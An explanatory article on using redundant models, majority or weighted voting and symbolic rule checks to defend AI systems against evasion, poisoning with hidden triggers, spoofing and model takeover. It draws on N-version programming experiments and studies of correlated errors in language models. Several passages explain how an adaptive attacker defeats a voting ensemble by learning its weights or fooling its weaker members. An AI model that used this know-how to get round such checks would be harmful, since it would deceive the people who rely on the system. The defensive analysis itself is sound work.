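# Redundant models, voting and symbolic rule checks as defences against attacks on AI systems

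## What are redundancy, voting and rule checks meant to protect against?

Redundancy, voting and rule checks are ways of keeping an AI system's decisions sound when part of the system is wrong. Redundancy means running more than one model, sensor or program, called members, for the same job, so that one failure doesn't necessarily decide the outcome. A voter, usually a small program, combines the members' outputs into one answer. A rule check then compares that answer with explicit statements about the world, such as "a stop sign is an octagon". Engineers have long used redundancy against accidents such as worn parts and programming mistakes, but failures that somebody causes on purpose are harder to protect against.

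Counter-AI is deliberate action to make an opponent's AI system misperceive, decide wrongly or stop working. An essay on The Forge, an Australian defence website, also uses the term for protecting AI systems, and slides from CSIAC (2022), a US defence information centre, use "counter-AI techniques" for the defender's own measures. The term is clearest when it refers only to attacks.

### Four routes into a system

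An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output, without changing the model itself. In the usual example, someone marks a stop sign so that a car's classifier, the model that labels what the camera sees, identifies it as a speed-limit sign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists this among the well-known cases, along with altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes.

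A poisoning attack alters training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. For example, if an attacker adds a few thousand photographs of grey inflatable boats, labelled as driftwood, to a coastguard's training set, the model may overlook grey inflatables even though the boats themselves are unaltered. A subtler version plants a hidden trigger, a feature that causes the misbehaviour when it appears in an input. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) describes both forms. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, produced the study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist.

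Spoofing feeds a sensor or receiver a false signal. For example, a ship's receiver that picks up a forged position message will plot a vessel where there is none, even if all the software on board is working correctly.

The remaining route is to take control of a working part of the system. For example, a maintenance laptop could replace one of the models with an altered copy that outputs whatever the attacker wants. Kunertova lists several such openings, including backdoors that a vendor has built into chips, control interfaces, data relays, and the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

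Evasion and spoofing take place while the system is running, but poisoning happens before it is deployed. A vote during operation therefore cannot undo poisoning, and at best the other models outvote the poisoned one. These categories can overlap, since a hidden trigger can enter through the training data or through a swapped model file, and the defender may never learn which. Vassilev and colleagues also cover privacy attacks, in which the attacker extracts training data or copies the model. Voting and rule checks address wrong outputs and do not directly prevent leaks, although a leak can help someone prepare any of the other attacks.

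### How real is the threat?

The British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office commissioned RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, published on 29 September 2026. Researchers at RAND Europe examined five scenarios of attacks on AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure. They concluded that governments should treat such attacks as a risk to stability between states as well as a technical problem. They argue that the damage can begin before any attack, because the mere belief that a country's AI systems are vulnerable undermines the credibility of its defence with allies and adversaries. Among other remedies, RAND recommends recovery plans and fallback options.

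In the Atlantic Council's study, Kunertova takes a calmer view, arguing that military AI brings no new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks. The consequences change, however, once commanders depend on the system to see and decide under pressure. Her interviewees and the experts at a closed workshop in Washington named four actions as most likely: blinding the sensors on reconnaissance platforms, spreading misinformation that the algorithms cannot fit to any pattern, cutting undersea cables, and spying in suppliers' laboratories. They judged humans to be the most vulnerable component, ahead of data, algorithms and computing power.

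Both studies rely on scenarios and expert judgement, which can show that an attack is plausible and worth planning for, but not how often attacks will occur. By contrast, the older *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) found that many attacks meant to hide objects from US military AI systems were infeasible to design and deploy, because the attacker would need too much knowledge and impractical access to the system. That finding is from 2022 and covers only hiding objects, so it does not settle whether spoofing or poisoning is feasible. It is consistent with the Washington list, which includes the crude method of blinding a sensor but not finely crafted images.

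The list also shows that redundancy is likely to help against some attacks much more than others. A radar can stand in for a blinded camera, but a second model gives no protection against spying in a supplier's laboratory, where the spy may steal both designs. When Kunertova tells NATO to "engineer redundancy", she mainly means rehearsed backup channels for passing information and data centres spread over several places, which is a broader idea than a set of models that vote.

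### Why an attack differs from a random fault

A classifier that mislabels one picture in a hundred will make about ten mistakes over a season in which a vessel meets a thousand objects at sea. The mistakes will be scattered over buoys, logs, gulls and boats, and most will be harmless. An operator can accept that error rate and plan around it, but it is an average over the pictures of objects the vessel happens to encounter.

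An attacker looks for the input on which the system is weakest and presents it when a mistake matters most. Reliability against faults is an average over the inputs that are likely to occur, while security against attack depends on the worst case among the inputs the attacker can produce, and on how hard a failing input is to find. An error rate of one in a hundred is therefore a poor guide to security. A designer can improve the average a great deal without improving the worst case. An attacker can also repeat a successful attack until somebody notices.

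The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI may be the most important AI battlefront* makes the familiar point that a defender has to cover every vulnerability because an attacker needs only one.

RAND warns that an ordinary malfunction of a fragile model can look the same as a deliberate attack and lead to miscalculation, and Kunertova makes the same observation about complex military systems. A mistake can have grave consequences whoever caused it. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial vessel after an AI system led analysts to believe that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The article cites this as an example of the risk of combining data from disparate sources. A defence that depended on first proving hostile intent would have come too late in that case.

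The hardest attacker to defend against is the adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against the whole of it. In a voting system, this attacker knows how many models vote, what kind they are, how their votes are weighted, which rules the check applies, and what the system does when a check fails. Real attackers know less, to varying degrees. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* summarises the range in the NIST taxonomy, from "white-box" attackers with full knowledge of the system to "black-box" attackers with limited access. Even with limited access, a patient attacker can infer a lot about a model's behaviour by querying it. This is presumably why the CSIAC slides list limits on probing alongside ensemble learning (using several models together) among the defences against evasion.

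Secrecy helps. Kunertova advises NATO to keep the internal design of its sensitive AI systems opaque, and Zhang and colleagues identified the need for detailed knowledge as one of the obstacles for attackers. But attackers are likely to spy on suppliers, and a defence that depends on their ignorance weakens once the design leaks. A trial against an attacker who doesn't know about the voter therefore measures the defence at its strongest.

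### The arrangement, stage by stage

In an invented example, an uncrewed patrol boat carries three camera classifiers, a radar, and a receiver for the position messages that ships broadcast. At dusk, a small contact appears ahead. The software must decide whether it is a buoy, which the patrol boat may pass at thirty metres, or a small crewed boat, which needs a wide berth. It is a crewed boat, and the people on board have painted the hull so that it will be mistaken for a buoy.

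The first checks apply to inputs such as camera frames, radar echoes and broadcast messages. Simple ones can catch a frozen camera, a frame washed out by glare, or a vessel whose reported position jumps twenty miles in a minute. The CSIAC slides list two techniques for this stage, anomaly detection and input conditioning, which means cleaning or transforming an input before it reaches the model. Any well-formed input still gets through, including a clear picture of a painted hull or a forged message that follows the required format exactly.

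The members come next, and each turns its input into a label for the contact. A single member cannot catch an error alone, because its own output is in doubt. Protection comes from the differences among members. Paint does not alter a radar track, and a pattern that misleads one classifier may have no effect on another that different people trained on different pictures. Comparing the members does not reveal a mistake they all share, which is called a common-mode failure. This can happen when all three classifiers have learned from the same poisoned photographs.

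The voter combines the labels. Let each classifier carry a weight of 0.2, the radar 0.3 and the receiver 0.1. The contact broadcasts nothing, as many small craft do not, so the receiver abstains. The radar shows the contact creeping along at two knots, and the tracking software votes "boat". The result now depends on how many classifiers the paint misleads:

| Classifiers that output "buoy" | Plain count, boat to buoy | Weighted sum, boat to buoy |
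|---|---|---|
| One | 3 to 1 | 0.7 to 0.2 |
| Two | 2 to 2 | 0.5 to 0.4 |
| Three | 1 to 3 | 0.3 to 0.6 |

In the middle row, both columns use the same evidence, but a plain count produces a tie while the weighted sum gives the right answer. Choosing the weights therefore means judging which members to trust, and an attacker who learns the weights can work out how many members to mislead. The voter catches errors only if they stay in the minority. If it reports only the winning label, it also discards the useful fact that the radar disagreed. An attacker who takes over the voter can ignore the members altogether.

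All three classifiers are wrong, so the rule check receives the answer "buoy". A symbolic rule is an explicit logical statement that software can check. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* (Hagos and Rawat, 2024) contrasts systems of such rules, in which people write down the facts and can usually see why a conclusion followed, with neural networks, which learn patterns from data and whose decisions are hard to interpret. The patrol boat's software might contain the rule that a contact that has travelled more than a hundred metres in two minutes is not a buoy, because a buoy lies at a mooring. At two knots, the contact has covered about 120 metres in that time, so the label contradicts the rule and the check catches a mistake that all three classifiers made.

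The radar supplied the decisive evidence in both the vote and the rule check. The three classifiers could outweigh it in the vote, but the rule gives it a veto. This veto is the check's strength, but it also exposes the check to attack, because anyone who can falsify the radar track can trigger or prevent it. The check also lets through every wrong answer that breaks no rule. If the crew had dropped anchor and waited, the track would have shown no movement and the check would have accepted the label "buoy".

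At the last stage the system either acts on the answer or, if a check has failed, switches to its fallback, a simple, safer behaviour. Here the patrol boat might slow down, stay two hundred metres away and ask an operator ashore. A fallback is useful because it can be right even while the label is still wrong, since two hundred metres is a safe distance from both a buoy and a boat. Which side should prevail when a rule and a vote conflict depends on the mission's priorities.

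Asking the shore for help takes time and the operator's attention, and an attacker may want to use up both. Vassilev and colleagues separate attacks on a system's integrity, which produce wrong outputs, from attacks on its availability, which keep it from doing its job. An attacker who only wants to delay the patrol boat can do so with a contact odd enough to fail the check, without winning the vote, and a dozen such contacts could delay the boat all night. Asking for help also requires a radio link, which an opponent can jam, so the boat needs something safe to do when nobody answers.

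## Do separately built versions fail independently?

In an N-version system, N separately built members do the same task and vote. The value of the vote depends on how often several members are wrong about the same input. Builders of these systems have traditionally assumed that separate teams make mistakes independently, and most of the calculated benefit of voting comes from that assumption. Researchers have tested it since the 1980s, first with programs written by students and lately with AI models, and the results have contradicted it. Voting has still usually reduced errors, but by much less than calculated.

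### The arithmetic of a vote

Take three members that each give a wrong answer on a fraction p of inputs, and assume that their failures are independent, so that one member's failure gives no information about the other two. The majority is wrong if two members fail or if all three do. The chance that one particular pair fails while the third member is right is p²(1 − p), and three members form three pairs. The chance that all three fail is p³. The majority therefore fails with probability

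3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If three members each fail independently on 10% of inputs, their majority vote fails on 2.8%. With five members, it fails on 0.9%. The proportional reduction is larger when the members are more accurate. Three members that each fail on 1% of inputs produce a majority that fails on about 0.03%. But if each of the three is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time, because voting amplifies whatever most members tend to do.

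Now suppose that on 5% of inputs a shared cause, such as glare or a badly worded sentence in the specification, makes all three members fail together. Each member's total failure rate stays at 10% if it also fails independently on 5.26% of the remaining inputs, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526 = 0.10. On those remaining inputs, the formula gives a wrong majority 0.8% of the time. The total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.8%, which is twice the figure for independent members. Testing the members one at a time would not reveal this difference, because each fails on 10% of inputs in both cases. Adding members hardly helps. With five, the majority is wrong on 5.1% of inputs, and no number of members can bring the rate below 5%.

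A common way to express this loss is the effective number of members. Let ρ be the correlation between two members' failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The effective number is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) applies this formula from survey statistics to teams of language models. The formula gives the effective number of members, which is how many independent members would produce an average as steady as that of the N correlated ones. With 15 members and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 15/8, or fewer than two. It stays below 1/ρ, which here is two, however large N becomes. In the shared-cause example, ρ is about 0.47, so the three members are worth about one and a half independent ones.

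A better voting rule doesn't remove the limit. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, model each member's error as the result of a hidden score that is partly shared by all members and partly the member's own. They prove that even the best possible rule for combining the answers leaves a minimum error rate, however many members vote. If each member errs 10% of the time and half of the variation in the hidden score is shared, their formula puts that minimum at about 3.5%, which is higher than the error rate of a majority vote among three independent members that each err 10% of the time.

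### The launch-interceptor experiment

Redundancy came to software from hardware, where three copies of a part usually wear out at different times. A programming mistake, by contrast, is present from the start and takes effect whenever an input triggers it. The success of redundant hardware therefore doesn't guarantee success in software, as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out.

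*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first large experiment designed to test whether separately built versions fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections, check fifteen conditions, and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Many of the conditions were geometric, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and answered questions only by email to avoid giving hints in conversation.

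Every program had to pass 200 random tests to be admitted. Each program got a different set, because a common set might have filtered the same faults out of all of them. The 27 programs then ran on a million random inputs, alongside a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from the reference.

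Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

By their figures, a single version failed on average on 700 inputs in a million, and a voting group of three failed on 40. If the versions had been equally good and independent, the formula would have given about 1.5. Voting cut failures to about a seventeenth, but the group still failed more than twenty times as often as the formula predicted.

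Algirdas Avizienis, who co-invented N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result in a series of papers. Their main complaint was that students working casually had produced poor programs, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that their versions were more reliable than those in the critics' own experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates. They also pointed to a NASA experiment in which four universities wrote 20 versions by a method close to the one the critics recommended. That team, which included one of the critics, also found that the versions did not fail independently.

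The critics had their own evidence from a study at Los Angeles, where programmers removed 82 faults from six versions before acceptance and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied convincingly that a voter compares outputs, so the study should be judged by how often versions failed on the same input, which the critics hadn't reported. In the 1986 programs, faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code, had caused failures on the same inputs.

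Knight and Leveson also disagreed with one critic, Mark Joseph, about what counts as a failure. Joseph argued that a voting system fails only if a majority of versions produce similar wrong outputs, because otherwise the voter can detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Joseph's view is right for systems with a fallback, where detecting the disagreement is enough, but not for systems that must produce an answer. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper describes two systems with fallbacks. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if they differed for too long, leaving the crew to land using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

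Knight and Leveson claimed only that the versions didn't fail independently on the problem they had set. They didn't show that N-version programming was useless, or that no method could produce independent versions. They demanded that anyone who claimed to have such a method measure coincident failures and publish the result.

### Why isolated programmers fail on the same inputs

The best-known explanation came out shortly before Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper. David Eckhardt and Larry Lee pointed out in 1985 that some inputs are harder than others. Let d be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. If two programmers work in complete isolation, the chance that both of their versions fail on that input is d². Over all inputs, the chance that both fail is the average of d², and by a standard identity

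average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d.

If the versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the first term alone. The variance is never negative, so two versions fail together at least as often as independence predicts. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard. This holds even if neither team copies from the other. Keeping teams apart prevents one source of common faults, but both teams still face the same hard parts of the problem.

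For example, if one input in ten is hard, and each version fails on 55% of the hard inputs and 5% of the easy ones, then each version fails on 10% of inputs overall. Two versions both fail on 3.25% of inputs, compared with 1% if their failures were independent, and a majority of three fails on 6.4%. Each version is wrong more often than not on the hard inputs, so voting slightly raises the failure rate there.

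That example also shows a weakness in the effective number. The correlation between two members is 0.25, compared with 0.47 in the shared-cause example, so the three members count as two instead of one and a half. Yet their majority fails more often, on 6.4% of inputs instead of 5.8%. The effective number is a useful warning about large groups of similar members, but it can't replace counting how often the majority is wrong.

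When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem they had found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar, which fits the theory.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

N-version programming stayed rare largely because hiring 27 programmers to do one job is expensive. Coding agents, which are AI models with software that lets them write, run and correct programs, have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to agents built from 23 models and five software frameworks, and had each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of 200-case admission test. Of the rest, twelve produced no usable program, five crashed, and four gave wrong answers.

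The 48 versions then ran on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The gap is 29 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. Changing the language or the agent did little to make versions fail on different inputs. In 146 pairs of versions written in different languages, both versions failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

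Most of the common failures came from one piece of geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points. Many versions computed the circle that passes through all three, which is larger when the triangle has an obtuse angle. For two other conditions, the specification was ambiguous about how to compare angles that are almost equal. Earlier analysis of the 1986 programs had also traced many coincident failures to geometric calculations, so people and coding agents seem to have trouble with the same kind of problem.

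Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed.

The published totals fit together exactly if eighteen of the 48 versions share one set of 419 failing inputs, and a further pair shares ten others. This grouping is an inference from the totals, but it explains how both results can be true:

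| Members of the group of three | Number of groups | Majority failures in a million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of the eighteen | 5,406 | 419 |
| Both versions of the further pair | 46 | 10 |
| Any other combination | 11,844 | 0 |

The versions do not fail independently, because eighteen of them go wrong on the same inputs. Voting still helps because those versions are in the minority in most groups of three, and because a fault in only one version can never get a majority.

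The fall in the average still overstates the benefit of voting, because one version failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all single-version failures, and any two sound partners outvote it. Without that version, and with the same grouping, the average would be about 173 failures for single versions and about 123 for groups of three. Voting did little against the shared geometric mistake. A version picked at random has a 37.5% chance of containing the mistake, and a group of three picked at random has a 31% chance of including at least two versions that contain it.

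Ron and colleagues used a single specification, and it has been in print for decades. The models may well have learned from some of the same texts about it. A different problem could produce more overlap or less. Older experiments, whose failure rates Knight and Leveson collected in their reply, suggest how widely the benefit can vary:

| Experiment | Versions | Failure rate, single version | Failure rate, vote of three | Failures divided by about |
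|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly, 1980s | 18 | 27% | 20% | 1.4 |
| Knight and Leveson, 1986 | 27 | 0.07% | 0.004% | 18 |
| NASA, 1980s | 20 | 0.6% | 0.02% | 30 |
| Ron and colleagues, 2026 | 48 | 0.039% | 0.013% | 3 |

John Kelly, a former student of Avizienis, ran his versions on only 100 inputs, which he may have chosen because they were difficult. If so, Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts that using several versions would help only a little, because versions tend to fail together on hard inputs. Inputs that an attacker has selected or manipulated may also be harder than ordinary ones.

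### Language models as voters

In all of these experiments, the members were programs written in advance. In many AI systems, the members are models that answer the question directly. If the question has several possible answers, it also matters whether the wrong members agree, because two correct models can outvote three wrong ones that each choose a different answer.

Separately built language models give the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, covering 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they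 agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that random choice is a low standard, because some wrong options are more plausible than others, but shared errors affect a vote among models in the same way whatever their cause.

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same underlying design. Accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. A designer who buys the three best models should therefore expect them to have many mistakes in common. Different brand names don't guarantee different errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

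When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 5 October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

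Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, which holds for somebody who already knows which model is best. The 15 models were right about 75% of the time on average, and the vote did better than eleven of them, so voting would have been better than picking a model at random. But 15 independent voters who were each right 75% of the time would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time, and the vote fell far short of that.

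They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. They infer that the models collectively know the answers, but that no unsupervised rule for combining them can recover that knowledge. The 98.4% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions. The score they report for combining the models also comes from a plain majority vote, which counts the weakest model as much as the best.

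Choosing models more carefully can recover some of the loss. Turkmen and colleagues add models one at a time, each time picking the one that contributes the most new information given those already chosen. On two sets of exam questions and one of film reviews, these panels did better than panels of the most accurate models with the same number of queries. If the models failed independently, both methods would choose the same panel, because the most accurate models would always be the best combination.

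A panel made of one model answering the same question several times is the cheapest kind and among the weakest. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 models in teams of up to 30 copies. On school mathematics problems, the chance that at least one copy found the right answer rose from 34% to 54% as the team grew, but the accuracy of the team's vote barely rose. As copies are added, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, so if that answer is wrong, a larger team is more likely to get the question wrong. The prompts required an answer before any reasoning, which probably lowered the scores, but voting would fail in the same way for any model whose most frequent answer is wrong.

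### How much of the promised gain survives

A raw improvement from voting is hard to interpret, because good members leave little to improve. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, propose a measure that allows for this, which they published in July 2026 and call redundancy effectiveness. They start from the average reliability of a group's members, then calculate how reliable a vote among them would be if their failures were independent, and then measure how reliable the vote actually is:

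redundancy effectiveness = (actual vote − average member) / (independent vote − average member).

A value of 1 means that voting achieved all the gain possible if the members had failed independently, and 0 means that it achieved none. A negative value means that the vote did worse than the average member.

Nogueira and colleagues had twelve language models write programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. They counted a program as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Groups of three achieved 0.43 of the reliability gain expected from independent failures and groups of five achieved 0.44, so adding two members barely changed that share. Reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.91 for groups of five. These figures imply that independent failures would have raised it to about 0.95.

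Their calculation of the independent vote treats all tests as equally hard. If Eckhardt and Lee are right, differences in difficulty alone will push the score below 1, even if the models share no particular misconception. A low score therefore measures how much of the benefit is missing, but doesn't identify the reason. Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 faulty programs to look for reasons. In one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs contained the same underlying error.

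Mixing models raised the score most, from 0.27 for groups of three programs from a single model to 0.44. Mixing programming languages raised it from 0.37 to 0.44, and varying the instructions only from 0.41 to 0.44. Groups drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, reached 0.59 with three members and 0.69 with five. Programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary cases.

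No combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98, and the best combination, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97. The Colombian-law test had the same outcome. Nogueira and colleagues sensibly advise anyone considering a vote among models to measure the strongest single model first.

That advice works only if a test can pick out the strongest model. In the Colombian-law test, 305 questions were enough because the leading model was clearly ahead of the others. The differences among the coding agents were much smaller. A version that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, so the admission test could hardly distinguish a version with the geometric mistake from a perfect one. Anyone choosing among the 48 on that evidence would have been almost guessing, and a vote would have been a reasonable precaution.

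More testing would narrow the choice only up to a point. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at the level of reliability life-critical software needs. Coincident failures at that level would be too rare to show up in any practical number of tests.

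## Does a vote among models stop manipulated inputs?

The failures counted so far happened on inputs that nobody had tampered with. When an attacker alters an image, a vote can help if the changes are designed to fool only one model, but it helps much less if they are designed to fool the whole group. In 2017 experiments that attacked the whole group, combining defences usually forced the attacker to alter the image more, but the attacks still succeeded.

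### Why one altered image fools several models

In a typical evasion attack on an image classifier, the attacker makes small changes to many pixels, chosen to push the model towards a wrong label. The altered image often transfers, meaning it also fools other models, including ones the attacker has never had access to.

The simplest kind of model shows why it happens. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results, and picks one of two classes depending on whether the total is above or below zero. The margin is the distance between the total and zero, counted as positive on the correct side. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, calculate what happens when an attacker finds the most damaging change of size η against one linear model and then shows the altered input to another.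 The second model's margin falls by

η × ‖w‖ × cos θ,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the second model's list of weights, treated as an arrow, and θ is the angle between the two models' arrows. If both point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the attack has its full effect on the second model. At 60 degrees it has half the effect, and at 90 degrees it has none.

Hsu and colleagues also show that the error rates of any two classifiers on a set of attacked inputs can differ by no more than the share of those inputs on which they disagree. If a second model nearly always agrees with the attacked one on these inputs, its error rate must therefore be nearly as high.

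Accurate models can't disagree often on ordinary inputs. If two models are each right on 95% of them, they give different answers on at most 10%. They may disagree far more often on attacked inputs, and voting as a defence depends on that extra disagreement.

Transfer matters most to an attacker who has access to only one model. An attacker who knows all the members can search for a single image that fools them all, because every member that reads the same camera frame receives the same altered pixels. The attacker can treat three classifiers and a voter as one larger model and use single-model attack methods with only small changes. Running the members on separate computers doesn't prevent this, because they still receive the same image.

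### The argument for diversity

If the models in an ensemble have different weaknesses, fewer of the possible changes to an image will fool most of them at once, and an attacker may need to make larger changes. Hsu and colleagues prove a theorem along these lines for ensembles drawn from a Rashomon set, the collection of models that are almost as accurate as the best one. Combining models from this set that differ enough can reduce the chance that one altered input affects them all.

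The correlation between pairs of members measures how different they are, so under the theorem a vote offers protection only when that correlation is low. Designers can't assume it will be, because separately built models often make the same mistakes even without an attack.

A short calculation shows how little transfer it takes to defeat a majority vote. Suppose an attacker designs an image that is certain to fool one of three members, and that it fools each of the other two with probability t, independently. The correct answer gets a majority only if both of the others resist, so the vote fails with probability

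1 − (1 − t)².

If t is 10%, the vote fails on 19% of these images. If t is 50%, it fails on 75%, which is worse than relying on either of the other two members alone.

Hsu and colleagues tested the effect of diversity among small decision trees, which reach an answer through a short series of yes-or-no questions. They worked out which changes to the inputs would fool the most accurate tree, then gave the altered inputs to the other trees. The trees whose answers on ordinary data differed most from that tree's were generally the most accurate on the altered inputs.

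They mainly propose rotating models instead of having them vote. An organisation that notices an attack could switch to another model that is about as accurate but behaves differently, without the delay and expense of retraining. Switching would stop an attacker from repeating a successful attack but would not prevent the first one.

They argue that attacking several different models at once is hard and sometimes impossible, and support this with further experiments on decision trees. They also say that no single measure of diversity guarantees protection against every adaptive attack. Decision trees with a few yes-or-no questions are much simpler than the networks that process camera images, so the result may not hold for those networks.

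Attackers can also use model diversity. Hsu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yao and others that found attacks transfer better when the attacker designs them against a varied group of stand-in models. An attacker who doesn't know which models are voting can therefore develop the attack on a varied group of stand-ins.

### When three models beat the best one

Even without an attacker, a vote can do worse than its best member, as in the Colombian-law test. In *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* (2019), Machida worked out when a majority vote of three models beats the best of them. The vote and the best model differ in only two situations. The vote corrects a mistake when the best model is wrong and the other two are right, and it loses a correct answer when the best model is right and the other two are wrong. The vote therefore beats the best model only if the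 first situation is more common than the second.

Machida's experiment with 10,000 handwritten digits did not meet this condition. A neural network classified 98.91% correctly, while a random forest and a support vector machine each scored about 97%. A vote among the three had an estimated accuracy of 98.07%. His published counts imply that the vote would correct 20 of the network's mistakes but lose 104 of its correct answers.

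Machida didn't test any attacks, but his condition shows how they would affect a vote. If an attack fools only the best member, the other two outvote it and correct the error. If it also fools one of the others, the vote and the best model are both wrong. If it fools only the two weaker members, the vote is wrong where the best model would have been right. An attacker who knows about the vote can therefore target just the two weaker members.

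Based on his results, Machida recommended using several models mainly to detect errors, by treating any disagreement as a warning. With the digits, this would have caught at least 43 of the network's 109 mistakes, while raising at least 373 warnings. All three models were wrong on the other 66, so these would have triggered a warning only where the models chose different wrong digits.

To get different answers with fewer resources, he also gave one model four versions of the same picture: the original, a shifted copy, a rotated copy and a copy with added noise. The results were poor for stop signs. Of 45 photographs, the model was right on all four versions of only 13 and wrong on all four versions of three. For the remaining 29, it read the original correctly but got at least one copy wrong, so a warning about the disagreement would have been a false alarm.

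### The traffic-sign experiment

In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) tested voting on attacked images. They trained three image classifiers of different designs, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, on the same photographs of traffic signs, then compared four main ways of combining their outputs. Two count labels, one with weights and one without. The other two, known as soft voting, add up the probabilities the models assign to each label, again with and without weights.

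The weights come from failure modes and effects analysis, a method that engineers use to list what can go wrong and rank it by risk. Gao and colleagues gave every possible confusion between two signs a severity score. Mistaking a pedestrian crossing for a school crossing scores 0 because the driver should be careful at both. Minor confusions score 1, and dangerous ones, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80, score 10. They then measured how often each model made each confusion on half of the test photographs:

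risk = sum of (probability of each confusion × its severity score).

Each model's weight is inversely proportional to its risk. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights were 0.126 for AlexNet, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.573 for EfficientNetB0. The score of 10 is a judgement, and a different score would change the weights.

Gao and colleagues used two standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method alters the image in a single step, and projected gradient descent alters it in a series of smaller steps, ten in this experiment. They set two limits on the size of the change, and the table gives the results for the smaller one. These results come from the other half of the test photographs, about 6,300 images.

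| Method | Correct, unaltered | Correct, one-step attack | Correct, ten-step attack | Severe errors, ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet alone | 94.28% | 92.95% | 46.90% | 539 |
| Majority of labels | 97.89% | 97.66% | 61.74% | 338 |
| Weighted count of labels | 98.16% | 97.82% | 60.74% | 62 |
| Soft vote | 98.34% | 98.07% | 61.85% | 66 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.35% | 98.15% | 62.20% | 48 |

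The one-step attack did little damage to any of the models, so it is a weak test of whether voting helps. The ten-step attack cut the accuracy of every voting scheme by at least 36 percentage points, and even the best scheme was wrong on about 38% of the signs.

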